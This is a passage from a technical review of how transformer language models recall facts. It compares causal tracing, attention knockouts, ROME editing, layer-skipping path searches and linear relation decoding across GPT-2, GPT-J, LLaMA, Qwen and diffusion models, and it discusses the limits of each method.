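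Schut and colleagues' trace of Mixtral-8x22B is thus the better evidence for an early site in a mixture-of-experts model, but it doesn't show what the experts contribute there. Restoring expert outputs at the last subject token, as Lu and colleagues did at the end of the prompt, could show this.

### Do larger models spread recall more widely?

This is still a conjecture because none of these studies measures the width of the early site in models of several sizes. The models' different depths would distort a comparison based on the published ten-layer plots.

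It is plausible that the site widens as models grow, because a deeper model has more layers to share the work. The Pythia depth study can't test this, because only its largest model gave a usable trace. Park and Jo inferred a wider spread in diffusion models, but they compared models of the same size and depth, so their result doesn't test it either.

Testing the conjecture would require separating the number of parameters from the number of layers. Qwen2.5 is convenient for this because its versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters both have 28 layers. An experimenter could trace facts that both models know, using the same restoration window, and calculate the site's width separately for each fact. If the larger model had wider sites, the number of layers couldn't be the reason. Tracing facts in GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL could then show what happens when the number of layers also rises,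 provided the window grows in proportion.

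## Do other methods point to the same layers?

A trace averaged over many facts can hide large differences between them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* traces facts in GPT-J separately. The researchers took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they recorded the peak layer, where restoring MLP outputs had the largest effect.

Many of the peaks were outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods usually change GPT-J. Some were in layers 1 to 3, and others were in layers 16 to 20, past the middle of the model's 28 layers. The researchers show the distribution only as a plot and don't say what share of the facts had peaks outside layers 4 to 9.

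The method may cause some of this scatter. At each layer, the researchers took the largest effect at any token, so a peak in layers 16 to 20 could come from an MLP module at the end of the prompt instead of the early site. The restoration window also distorts peaks near the edges of the network. With a ten-layer window, the point plotted at layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10, while the one at layer 1 covers only layers 1 to 5, which gives layer 5 an advantage. When the researchers narrowed the window, peaks clustered at layer 5 moved towards layer 1, and those at layer 24 moved towards layer 28.

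The peak layer of a single fact is therefore uncertain by several layers, and this much scatter limits what an average can show. Suppose one fact has effects of 10, 8, 7, 2 and 0 percentage points in five successive layers, and another has 0, 2, 7, 8 and 10. The averages are 5, 5, 7, 5 and 5, which peak at the third layer, although the facts themselves peak at the first and fifth. Similarly, the MLP peak at layer 17 in GPT-2 XL is correct for the average of 1,000 facts, but it doesn't show where any one of them peaks.

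### Tracing barely predicts where an edit succeeds

If tracing shows which layer stores a fact, one might expect edits to work best at that layer. The researchers tested this with ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP module. They edited facts at nine layers of GPT-J and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer. They measured success as the rise in the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

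At layer 6, the default editing layer for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success across facts was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly less well for facts with stronger tracing effects. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

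This test is weaker evidence against tracing than these figures suggest, because almost every edit succeeded outside the last layer, leaving little variation to predict. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. The choice of layer explains so much of the variation mainly because edits at the last layer fail.

But tracing predicted editing results no better where those results varied more. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation in ROME's paraphrase score, which measures how well an edit carries over to paraphrases of the prompt. Tracing added 2.4 percentage points, leaving about 70% unexplained. The researchers also tried four editing methods on five tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation in the main success score. They reached the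 same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with tracing effects measured only at the last subject token.

Tracing added only 0.2 points among 74 facts with concentrated effects, meaning that at most three layers besides the peak had at least half the peak effect. The researchers checked these facts separately because most facts may be spread over so many layers that an edit at almost any layer hits part of them.

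That selection probably missed many of the facts it was meant to find. Five-layer windows blur the traces, so even a fact that depended on a single layer would fail the test unless that layer was near the edge of the network. The 74 facts therefore can't be taken as a count of facts with narrow sites, and they may overrepresent sites near the edges.

The traces may still be right despite their weak link with editing, as the researchers point out. A trace measures which internal values carry information about the right answer during one run. An edit adds a new output, optimised to produce a different answer, which can override what other layers contribute. Even if layers 10 to 14 all make "Seattle" more likely, a strong enough output from layer 6 can still make the model name another city. The researchers hypothesise: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A successful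 edit would then show that a layer can store a fact, while a trace gives evidence about which layers already do.

### Three steps of recall

Knockouts are a better check on the traces than edits are, because they test what an undamaged run depends on. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) used them to study 1,209 facts in GPT-2 XL and 1,199 in GPT-J. Unlike tracing, which looks for where information is located, the study blocked attention links between tokens to find where information moves.

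An attention module calculates how much weight token r gives to each earlier token c:

weight(r, c) = softmax over c of [score(r, c) + mask(r, c)]

Setting the mask to −∞ makes the attention weight zero, so token r receives nothing directly from token c in that layer. Geva and colleagues blocked links from the last token of the prompt in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL and five of GPT-J. They blocked the links in several layers together because information blocked in one layer may already have crossed in an earlier one.

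Blocking the last token's links to the subject lowered the right answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest drop from blocking in the middle to upper layers. Blocking its links to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop from blocking in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

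Part of the 60% comes from the attention sink at the first position. When the subject comes first in the prompt, blocking it also blocks the sink. When links to the first position were left open, blocking the subject caused a loss of at most 40%, though the overall pattern stayed the same.

In GPT-2 XL, the researchers also blocked the links to all but one of the subject's tokens. The prediction usually survived when the remaining link led to the last subject token, but the probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when it led to an earlier one. This is good evidence for the claim about the last subject token, because the test doesn't depend on noise or on restoring values.

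From these and further experiments, Geva and colleagues proposed that recall happens in three steps. First, early MLP modules add information about the subject to the state of the last subject token. The researchers measured this with the attributes rate, on which Choe and colleagues later based their objects rate. The attributes rate is the share of the state's 50 top-ranked words that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, and it rose through the layers to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

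Zeroing ten successive early MLP outputs at the last subject token cut GPT-2 XL's attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs in the same way cut it by less than 30%. But the lists of matching words were long, averaging 1,154 words per subject for GPT-2 XL, so the attributes rate, like the objects rate, measures general association with a subject rather than recall of a particular fact.

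In the second step, information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt. In the third, attention at that token uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's state. When the researchers converted each attention output at the last token into its top word, it matched the model's answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of facts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. The figures for MLP outputs were 31.3% and 41%, which supports the claim that attention plays a larger role than MLPs at the end of the prompt.

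The third experiment also connects the enriched subject to the specific answer, which the attributes rate alone couldn't do. When the researchers gave the attention modules an earlier, less processed state of the subject, the extraction rate in GPT-2 XL fell by up to half.

The account differs from the one that Meng and colleagues proposed, in which attention copies what the MLP modules have recalled. Just before extraction in GPT-2 XL, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words in the subject's state, so attention must do some selecting. In 30.2% of GPT-2 XL's extractions and 39.3% of GPT-J's, the researchers also found an attention head whose weights linked the subject directly to the answer. They conclude that attention modules hold some facts too. The measurement of the heads' weights is rough, because it applies them to plain word embeddings instead of the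 states that the heads receive.

Geva and colleagues emphasize the lower MLP layers, while the traces of GPT-2 XL peak at layer 17. Some of this difference comes from how the two groups label their ten-layer windows. The knockout window is plotted at its first layer, but the tracing window is plotted four layers above its first, so the same ten layers appear four layers earlier in the knockout plot.

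Knockouts also make early layers look more important because removing an early output changes the input to every later module, and the damage builds up. In a trace, an early output restored at one token is added to a state that is still mostly noise. The two methods could therefore give different weight to early and middle layers even if the model processes the fact in the same way.

### Gradients, knockouts and edits in diffusion models

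Park and Jo quantified how closely the methods agreed for LLaDA and Dream, the two diffusion models they had traced. At the last subject token, they compared the layer-by-layer curve from tracing with curves from gradient attribution, MLP knockout and editing.

Gradient attribution estimates how much each MLP output contributes to the answer without changing the run:

α = Σh mh · ∂log P(o)/∂mh

Here mh is one number in the MLP output, P(o) is the probability of the right answer, and the sum runs over all the numbers in that output. The derivative measures how much the log-probability changes for a small change in mh. Park and Jo took the absolute value of α and averaged it over facts. They ran the ten-layer MLP knockout in both LLaDA and Dream. They moved a window of four edited layers through the network to produce the editing curve.

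They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the layers and ignores the size of the effects:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

In this formula, n is the number of layer windows and d is the difference between a window's ranks on the two curves. If tracing ranks four windows 1, 2, 3, 4 and another method ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. These were the results:

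| Method compared with tracing | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| MLP knockout | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Editing success | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Gradient attribution and knockout both pointed to the early to middle layers, as tracing had. Attribution was also strongest at the last subject token. The early MLP site in these models is therefore unlikely to result from the noise used in tracing.

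The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Neighbouring ten-layer windows share nine layers, which makes the curves smooth, and LLaDA's 32 layers have room for only three non-overlapping windows. Two smooth curves that both decline after the early layers will have a high rank correlation even if their peaks are several layers apart. Attribution and knockout also aren't independent checks, since α is a linear estimate of the effect of setting the same output to zero.

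In Dream, edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing identified. Small differences between successful edits therefore determine the ranks, which helps explain the correlation of 0.33.

The value of 0.98 for editing in LLaDA and the near-zero correlations in GPT-J can both hold, because the two studies compared different things. Park and Jo averaged over facts and compared layers, while *Does Localization Inform Editing?* fixed the layer and compared facts. A model's early layers could, on average, show stronger traces and more successful edits than its late layers, even if the strength of a fact's trace at layer 6 didn't predict how well an edit to that fact would work there.

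### Skipping whole layers

These averaged curves don't show which layers a single fact needs. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the necessary layers one fact at a time. For each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts whose one-token answers the model predicted correctly.

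One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which should end in "German". They first find the layer after which the model no longer needs to process the name. To do this, they use an operation called lock, which copies the state of "Angela Merkel" after a chosen layer into all higher layers, while the model processes the rest of the prompt as usual. If they lock the name too early, the model predicts a generic word such as "The". Layer 9 is the earliest layer at which they can lock the name and the model still predicts "German".

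An operation called isolate tests which of the layers up to that point the name has to pass through. It uses a second prompt, about Bill Gates, for which the model predicts "English". The experimenters choose a set of layers, send the original embedding of "Angela Merkel" straight into the first one, and feed each chosen layer's output directly into the next chosen one. In the skipped layers, they replace the name's state with the state of "Bill Gates" from the second prompt, so a later word that attends to the name in those layers receives information about Gates.

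The search starts at the embedding and looks for the longest jump that still produces "German". A jump to layer 5 produces "English", but a jump to layer 4 works. From there, the longest jump that works is to layer 8. The search continues until the model still gives the right answer with the name's state locked. Hochman and colleagues call the list of layers a minimal path.

### How many layers do the paths skip?

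On average, the model needed no further processing of the subject after layer 4.61 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 7.97 of 36 in Qwen, although some facts took until layer 15 or even 20. The mean path length was 5.91 in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding as one step. Because the layers are numbered from zero, the averages fit together as follows:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of the final layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
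| Layers from the start to that point | 5.61 | 8.97 |
| Mean number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Layers used | 4.91 | 6.97 |
| Path length, including the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |

The description of retrieval as "non-contiguous" fits Qwen much better than LLaMA. About two thirds of LLaMA's paths skip no layers, and its average path uses 88% of the layers up to the layer where it ends. Qwen's paths are longer and so have more layers to skip, but they also skip a larger share of them, using 78% on average.

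Most facts need several layers of subject processing, which is some evidence that retrieval is distributed. But a path of five layers doesn't show that the model stores the fact in all five. Skipping a layer removes both its attention module and its MLP, and some layers in the path may only join the pieces of a name while others retrieve the fact.

For the same reason, these results can't settle whether Qwen relies on early attention, a question on which Choe and colleagues got conflicting results. The results here also don't test the claim about the last subject token, because lock and isolate treat all the tokens of the name as a unit.

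### Why do the paths end so early?

LLaMA's paths end after about 18% of its layers and Qwen's after 25%, both well before the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL. This comparison involves different measurements as well as different models. After a lock, the attention and MLP modules at the last token still run in all the remaining layers, so the locked state may only need to identify Angela Merkel clearly enough for those modules to retrieve "German". Locking the state shows only that the subject's own tokens need no more processing. It can't establish Hochman and colleagues' conclusion that the attribute is fully available at the end of the path.

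They tested whether the states along each path identified the subject. Using Patchscopes, they inserted each state into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model wrote out the subject's full name. At least one state produced the name on only 12.9% of LLaMA's paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. They infer that a model can recall an attribute without first forming an explicit identity for the subject. That may be right, but a state could also identify the subject in its original prompt and fail to produce the name in a different one.

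Further tests show that the state at the end of the path is necessary but often not enough. When the experimenters overwrote it, and the states above it, with those of a different subject, the model lost the right answer in more than 99% of cases. They then gave the model the final state in various layers and counted how often it still failed:

| Layers that receive the final state | Other layers | Failures in LLaMA | Failures in Qwen |
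|---|---|---|---|
| All layers above the path's end | state of another subject | 44.5% | 56.1% |
| Path layers and all layers above | state of another subject | 34.5% | 53.2% |
| Every layer | none | 37.0% | 62.7% |

Hochman and colleagues take this as evidence that earlier states along the path also matter, because information from them reaches later words. In a separate test, 50.1% of LLaMA's paths and 63.8% of Qwen's had at least one layer that needed to pass correct information to later words. Sometimes this was necessary as early as layer 0, which the researchers had not expected.

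The failures in the table could also have other causes. In the first two rows, the later words receive information about two different people. In the last row, the lowest layers receive a state that has already passed through several layers, which never happens in a normal run.

Which of the two model families comes first also depends on the measure. *The Quantum Sieve Tracer* found an earlier tracing peak in a small Qwen model than in a small Llama model, but in the path study LLaMA finished processing the subject before Qwen. The models differ in version and size, so neither result shows that one family generally recalls facts earlier.

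### Alternative paths

The first search covered only paths that ended by the earliest sufficient layer. When Hochman and colleagues extended the search to the top of the network, they found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives averaged 9.47 steps in LLaMA and 10.47 in Qwen. They ended much later, at a mean layer of 13.93 in LLaMA and 18.06 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could join the beginning of the first path to the end of the alternative and still get the right answer.

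These results show that more than one set of layers can process the subject well enough. The search was greedy, taking the longest jump available at each step, so it may have missed many other sets.

It is much less clear whether a model uses the alternative paths in a normal run. Hochman and colleagues themselves doubt it, and suggest that the deeper paths could be useless remnants of training. In LLaMA, the subject's state is usually sufficient by about layer 5, so a normal run may not need a path that ends near layer 14.

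The position of the alternative paths also depends on the procedure. In one check, Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with the latest state from the path instead of the state of another subject. The first paths hardly changed, with mean lengths of 5.88 in LLaMA and 7.92 in Qwen, but the alternatives ended later, on average at layer 17.73 in LLaMA and 20.87 in Qwen. The researchers suspect that conflicting information about another subject had made the model finish earlier in the original procedure.

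They also suggest that the paths could explain why tracing predicts editing so poorly. An edit might succeed because it changes a step that the subject has to pass through, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. They didn't run any edits to test this. The GPT-J results fit the idea only partly, since ROME succeeded at nearly every layer tried, up to layer 25 of 28. If GPT-J finishes processing the subject as early as LLaMA does, many of those edits came after the last necessary step and must have worked by overriding what earlier layers contributed.

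## Does the kind of relation change the pattern?

CounterFact contains many relations, such as birthplace, employer, native language and headquarters, and most researchers who trace its facts average over all of them. Common relations dominate the average, so a rare relation could have a quite different pattern without changing the average much.

Suppose 80 of 100 facts are about native languages, and for each of these, restoring the last subject token raises the right answer's probability by 10 percentage points, while restoring the first has no effect. The other 20 are about headquarters, and for each of these, restoring the last token adds 1 point and restoring the first adds 6. The averages over all 100 facts, 8.2 points for the last token and 1.2 for the first, suggest that the last subject token matters most, but the first matters more for every headquarters fact.

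The kind of relation could change which tokens, layers or modules matter. The evidence on tokens comes from single traces. The evidence on layers comes mainly from experiments that skip layers or predict the answer from one hidden state. The most detailed evidence on modules concerns the end of the prompt, not the early site. None of these experiments averages restoration traces separately for each relation and compares tokens, layers and modules.

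### An uneven mix of facts

Keeping only the facts that a model gets right can make the mix of relations more uneven. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested models on 47 relations and took most of the factual ones from CounterFact. The table shows the mean number of facts that two models completed correctly in six large relations.

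| Relation | Facts | GPT-2 XL correct | GPT-J correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark's continent | 947 | 422 | 798 |
| Person's native language | 919 | 697 | 720 |
| Landmark's country | 836 | 274 | 565 |
| Person's occupation | 821 | 42 | 132 |
| Company's headquarters | 674 | 149 | 316 |
| Person's instrument | 513 | 144 | 238 |

The native-language and occupation relations start with similar numbers of facts, but GPT-2 XL gets about 17 times as many native-language facts right. Each prompt included eight solved examples, so the counts would differ in an ordinary tracing experiment. Still, a set of "known" facts can contain far more facts from one relation than from another.

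The mix of relations also changes from model to model. In this dataset, GPT-2 XL correctly completes more facts about native languages than about landmarks' continents, while GPT-J does the opposite. When researchers filter facts separately for each model, a difference between two models' averaged traces could therefore come partly from the different relations left in each set.

Relations also differ in how much the subject's name reveals about the answer. A personal name often suggests a native language, and some product names include the maker's name, but a company's name seldom indicates its headquarters city. If one word in the name is a strong clue, that word may matter more than the last word.

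### Names in which the last word isn't decisive

The four exceptional traces that Meng and colleagues published for GPT-2 XL don't all contradict the same claims. In the trace about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive effect at "Windows" came from MLP modules, and information also seemed to pass through attention at "Media". This trace contradicts the claim about the last subject token but still supports a leading role for MLP modules.

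The traces for Mitsubishi Electric and Madame de Montesson are also exceptions to the claim about the last subject token, because the first word of each name was decisive. In one of them, restoring the last subject token made the right answer less likely. Meng and colleagues discuss only which word mattered in these traces, so they add little to the evidence on modules or layers.

The fourth exception, about the instrument a person plays, departs further from the pattern. No run of MLP outputs anywhere in the name was decisive, so the trace contradicts the claims about both the token and the module. It also has no early MLP site whose layer could be compared with the average peak. Meng and colleagues call this a typical low-confidence trace and suggest that the model used the word "performing" to guess the piano.

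That explanation needs qualifying, because the noise was added only to the name, not to the word "performing". Restoring a state at "performing" can help only by bringing back information that had reached that token from the name, perhaps only that the subject is a person. If the model had guessed the piano from "performing" alone, noise on the name would have done little damage, leaving little to restore.

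Meng and colleagues don't report any of the four as an exception to the late site.

Another of their traces counts against the relation as the cause of these exceptions. In a very similar sentence about NTFS, a file system that Microsoft developed, the decisive MLP effect was at the last letter of the name. The relation and the answer were essentially the same as for Windows Media Player, where the decisive token was at the beginning of the name.

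The position of the most informative word explains the pattern better than the kind of relation does. "Windows" points to Microsoft before the model reaches "Media Player", whereas the letters of "NTFS" identify the file system only when they are all present. A relation could still affect the average if many of its subjects have the same type of name. To separate the two influences, an experimenter could take one relation, such as a product's maker, and average the traces separately for names that begin with a strong clue and names that don't.

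Meng and colleagues chose these traces as illustrations and don't say how common such exceptions are among their 1,000 facts. The traces show that the decisive token can move, but not how often it moves for any given relation.

### Do some relations need more layers?

When a prompt opens with "The Space Needle", the hidden states at those tokens are the same whether the next words ask for the city or the height. The relation can't change what the model computes at a subject that opens the prompt, but it can change which of those results the model uses later. If information about the continent becomes usable at layer 4 and information about the architect at layer 9, traces for the two relations could peak at different layers.

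Hochman and colleagues looked for such differences in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For relations with at least 50 facts, they compared minimal paths, the lists of layers a subject has to pass through before the model can answer. Broad relations such as continent sometimes needed fewer layers than specific ones such as headquarters. Relations also differed in which layers they used, as well as how many.

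They describe the link with specificity as anecdotal. Ranking the relations by path length gave different orders in LLaMA and Qwen, and the order changed again for the alternative paths, which end in deeper layers. If headquarters were simply harder to recall than continents, the order should have been more stable.

The number of possible answers could also explain the examples that do fit. There are only a few continents, so a rough representation of a landmark may be enough for the model to rank the right one first, but a company could have its headquarters in any of hundreds of cities. A longer path for headquarters may therefore mean that the model needs a more precise representation of the subject, not that it stores this kind of fact in more layers.

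Word order might matter too. The relation can influence the states at the name in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where it comes first, but not in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", where it comes after the name. Hochman and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort their prompts by word order, then compared path lengths and end layers within relations that had enough prompts.

Hochman and colleagues found no strong trend with word order. When the subject came first, the paths ended in later layers in LLaMA but not in Qwen. Few prompts had this order, and the researchers say the small sample may have hidden an effect, so the result doesn't show that word order is unimportant.

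### How easily can the answer be read from the subject?

Hernandez and colleagues studied how simple a calculation could turn a model's state at the last subject token into the model's answer. They worked mainly with GPT-J and repeated the experiments on GPT-2 XL and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. They tested 47 relations, including 26 factual ones as well as commonsense and linguistic relations and social biases.

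For each relation, they replaced all the processing between the subject's state and the prediction with one linear formula:

o ≈ βWs + b

Here, s is the state at the last subject token after a chosen layer, and o is the final state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next token. The matrix W measures how o changes when s changes slightly, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The vector b is a constant offset. Because W underestimates how much o changes, the researchers multiplied W by a constant β, set to 2.25 for GPT-J.

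They then applied the formula to new subjects and counted how often it gave the same first token as the full model. They call this rate faithfulness. Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations, but it varied widely. In GPT-J, it was 93% for the superlative form of an adjective, 84% for a country's capital, 78% for an athlete's sport and 41% for a person's occupation.

For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6%, although GPT-J named 69 chief executives correctly. Choosing another layer didn't help. The formula did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations have too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer, so it may use a more complicated process across several layers.

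Differences in wording are unlikely to explain the range. Four versions of the capital-city prompt gave rates between 84% and 87%, and three versions of the occupation prompt gave 41% to 46%. The number of possible answers is a more serious complication, because random guesses succeed more often when there are few. Differences in rates between relations therefore don't depend only on how the model represents them.

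The order of the relations was fairly similar across models, unlike the order by path length. The rank correlation was 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA, and 0.58 between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA. So how directly an answer can be calculated from the subject's state seems to depend on the relation in a way that partly carries over between models. But the path study used different models, and the two measures needn't agree, since a model could take many layers to build a state from which the answer is easy to calculate.

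For an athlete's sport, the formula worked in GPT-J from about layer 7 to layer 17 of 28, then failed abruptly. When the researchers removed the words that express the relation, so that the sport directly followed the name, the formula kept improving in later layers. They suggest that the later layers normally replace information about the subject with information needed to predict the next word. The layer where the formula fails may therefore depend on what follows the name as well as on where the model recalls the sport.

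A high rate alone doesn't prove that the model uses the information in this way. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by using the formula in reverse to calculate a change to the subject's state that should produce a different answer, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. In GPT-J, these changes succeeded 81% of the time on average, at the best layer for each relation. They tended to succeed more often for relations with higher faithfulness (a correlation of 0.84).

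As a benchmark, they replaced the subject's state with another subject's, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They plotted the results separately for selected relations, which is closer to a trace broken down by relation and can show whether the layer shifts from one relation to another. But they replaced the whole state, and only at the last subject token, so the test can't show whether the token or module shifts.

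### How the relation contributes to the answer

The relation has a more direct influence at the end of the prompt. Chughtai and colleagues studied this mainly in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using 106 handwritten prompts for ten relations. They left out prompts whose answer the model could copy from the subject's name, such as one asking which city the Sydney Opera House is in.

They used direct logit attribution, which converts the output of one component into the amount it adds to each possible answer's logit. For attention heads, they divided this amount into a part that came from the subject's tokens and a part that came from the relation's tokens. They found four mechanisms:

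- Subject heads attend mainly to the subject and promote things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum.
- Relation heads attend mainly to the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries.
- Mixed heads take information from both.
- MLP modules at the last token also promote many answers that fit the relation, without favouring the right one.

A model can identify the answer by combining mechanisms that don't identify it alone. If one mechanism promotes "Italy" and "Rome" and another promotes "Italy" and "Spain", "Italy" can get the highest total score when the model adds their outputs.

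The addition occurs within one mixed head. For the sport that Michael Jordan plays, the relation's words contributed slightly more to "games" (1.08) than to "basketball" (1.03). The name contributed 0.40 to "basketball" and about 0.27 to "games", which put "basketball" ahead by 1.43 to 1.35 in total.

Subject heads can also promote facts about the subject that are irrelevant to the prompt. When the prompt was about which country Michael Jordan was from, a subject head still promoted "basketball". This fits the idea that a model retrieves several facts at the subject's name and selects among them later.

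The balance between the mechanisms varied from one relation to another. Chughtai and colleagues removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the output and measured how much the loss rose, where a higher loss means a lower probability for the right answer. These are five of the relations they tested:

| Relation | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLP modules removed |
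|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport a person plays | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Country of a landmark | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| League a person plays in | +170% | +97% | +186% | +105% |
| University of a professor | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
| Main nutrient in a food | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

Removing the relation heads made the largest difference for a landmark's country but hardly mattered for a food's main nutrient. The MLP modules mattered most for sports and universities. These differences are large, but each row is based on only 6 to 15 prompts. The percentages also exaggerate some contrasts, because the initial loss for nutrients was about three times as high as for countries.

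Over the whole dataset, the three groups of attention heads together supplied about 70% of the right answer's logit, and the MLP modules supplied 30%. This fits the claim that attention dominates at the end of the prompt. The MLP results in the table seem to contradict that claim at first because the table divides attention among the three groups but keeps the MLP modules together.

Causal tracing would probably miss much of this MLP contribution. If an MLP module promotes every sport whenever the prompt is about which sport someone plays, adding noise to the athlete's name hardly changes the module's output. Restoring the clean output then makes little difference, even though the model's answer depends on it. The same applies to relation heads, which together with MLP modules supplied 54% of the logit in Pythia. A trace that adds noise only to the subject could therefore miss a large part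 of how the model produces its answer.

A larger model may combine the subject and relation earlier. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, even though it attended only to the relation's words. When they blocked attention from those words to the name, the head no longer favoured the right sport. Information about the athlete had therefore already moved to the relation's tokens. This move happens after the subject's name, so it doesn't show that the early site itself has moved.

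Switching off individual neurons is another way to look for parts of a model that respond to the relation. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports neurons that affect recall of facts with a given relation, regardless of the subject. Switching off more of them made the model fail on more facts of that relation. Some neurons served several relations, including ones not closely related, and switching off the neurons for one relation sometimes improved the model's answers for another.

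These neurons are further evidence that recall depends on more than the subject's name. When a prompt opens with its subject, they can respond to the relation only after the name, so that response can't be part of the early site.

### Commonsense statements and grammar

A question about the Space Needle's location has one expected answer, but a commonsense question, such as what people eat, may have many. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, therefore had GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL judge whole statements, such as "Soil absorbs oil", as true or false. They ran separate traces with noise on the subject, the verb or the object.

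Without further training, the models did badly at this task, so restoration had little to recover, and the traces showed no pattern. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on the task, they found clear effects at the subject, verb and object.

This shows that the subject isn't always the only important part of a statement, but it doesn't mean that all three parts matter equally. For example, adding noise to the verb can't reveal effects at the subject, because the subject comes before it. Fine-tuning may also have created the pattern, so the traces can't show how the original models handled common sense.

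The layers and modules involved change more clearly for grammar. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* applied Meng and colleagues' settings to two kinds of agreement between words. For determiner-noun agreement, as in "this book" and "these books", the split between early MLP modules and late attention disappeared. For subject-verb agreement, the MLP effect was strongest at layers 30 to 35 and the attention effect at about layer 25, which reverses the order found for facts.

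## Does the pattern depend on whether the model really recalls the fact?

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" either because it has learned where Lindgren was born or because her name sounds Swedish. Most tracing studies keep every prompt the model gets right without separating the two cases, so their averages may include many facts that the model didn't recall.

Saynova and colleagues developed PRISM, a method for sorting a model's predictions into generic text, guesswork, heuristics and exact recall. They applied it to GPT-2 XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, then ran causal tracing on each type of prediction separately. The early MLP site appeared clearly only for exact recall.

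### Three tests for recall

The fact-completion test is about the kind of word the model predicts. After "was born in", a place name passes and "the" fails.

A prediction passes the confidence test if it is among the model's three most likely next tokens for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. If it appears for only one paraphrase, it counts as a guess. The experimenters left out the cases in between.

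The third test is for reliance on surface cues, and it uses three filters:

- The overlap filter catches answers that appear in the subject's name, such as "Hell" for a person called Olre Hellspirit.
- The name filter prompts the model for a city or country where the person's name is common, and checks whether the answer is among its top ten predictions.
- The prompt filter replaces the subject with a generic word such as "she" or "it", and checks whether the answer is still in the top ten.

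These filters can miss a cue, so the experimenters also used Wikipedia page views from 2019 to estimate whether the model had memorised facts about a subject. They treated facts about subjects with more than 1,000 views as probably memorised.

The experimenters used seven relations: place of birth, place of death, citizenship, field of work, country of origin, place where an organisation was formed, and the country or region that a city is the capital of. Each has at least five templates in ParaRel that begin with the subject and end with the object. They avoided relations whose answers often overlap with the subject's name or come mostly from a few options.

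The exact-recall examples have well-known subjects and correct, confident answers that no filter flagged. The guesswork examples have little-known subjects and answers, right or wrong, that the model gave for only one paraphrase. The heuristics examples have invented names as subjects, so the model could not have memorised facts about them, and confident answers that exactly one filter flagged. The generic prompts are openings of Wikipedia sentences whose next word is neither a number nor capitalised.

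| Type | Example from GPT-2 XL | Prediction | GPT-2 XL prompts | Llama 2 7B prompts | Llama 2 13B prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Nara also enjoyed success in | the | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Sonar Kollektiv originated in | Russia | 3,282 | 2,917 | 2,822 |
| Heuristics | Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of | Ukraine | 8,352 | 8,414 | 9,224 |
| Exact recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of | Singapore | 1,322 | 5,481 | 5,995 |

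The exact-recall counts include many paraphrases of the same facts. GPT-2 XL's 1,322 prompts cover only 191 facts, while the prompts for the two Llama models cover 580 and 601 facts. If the published confidence intervals treat every prompt as independent, they are too narrow, especially for GPT-2 XL.

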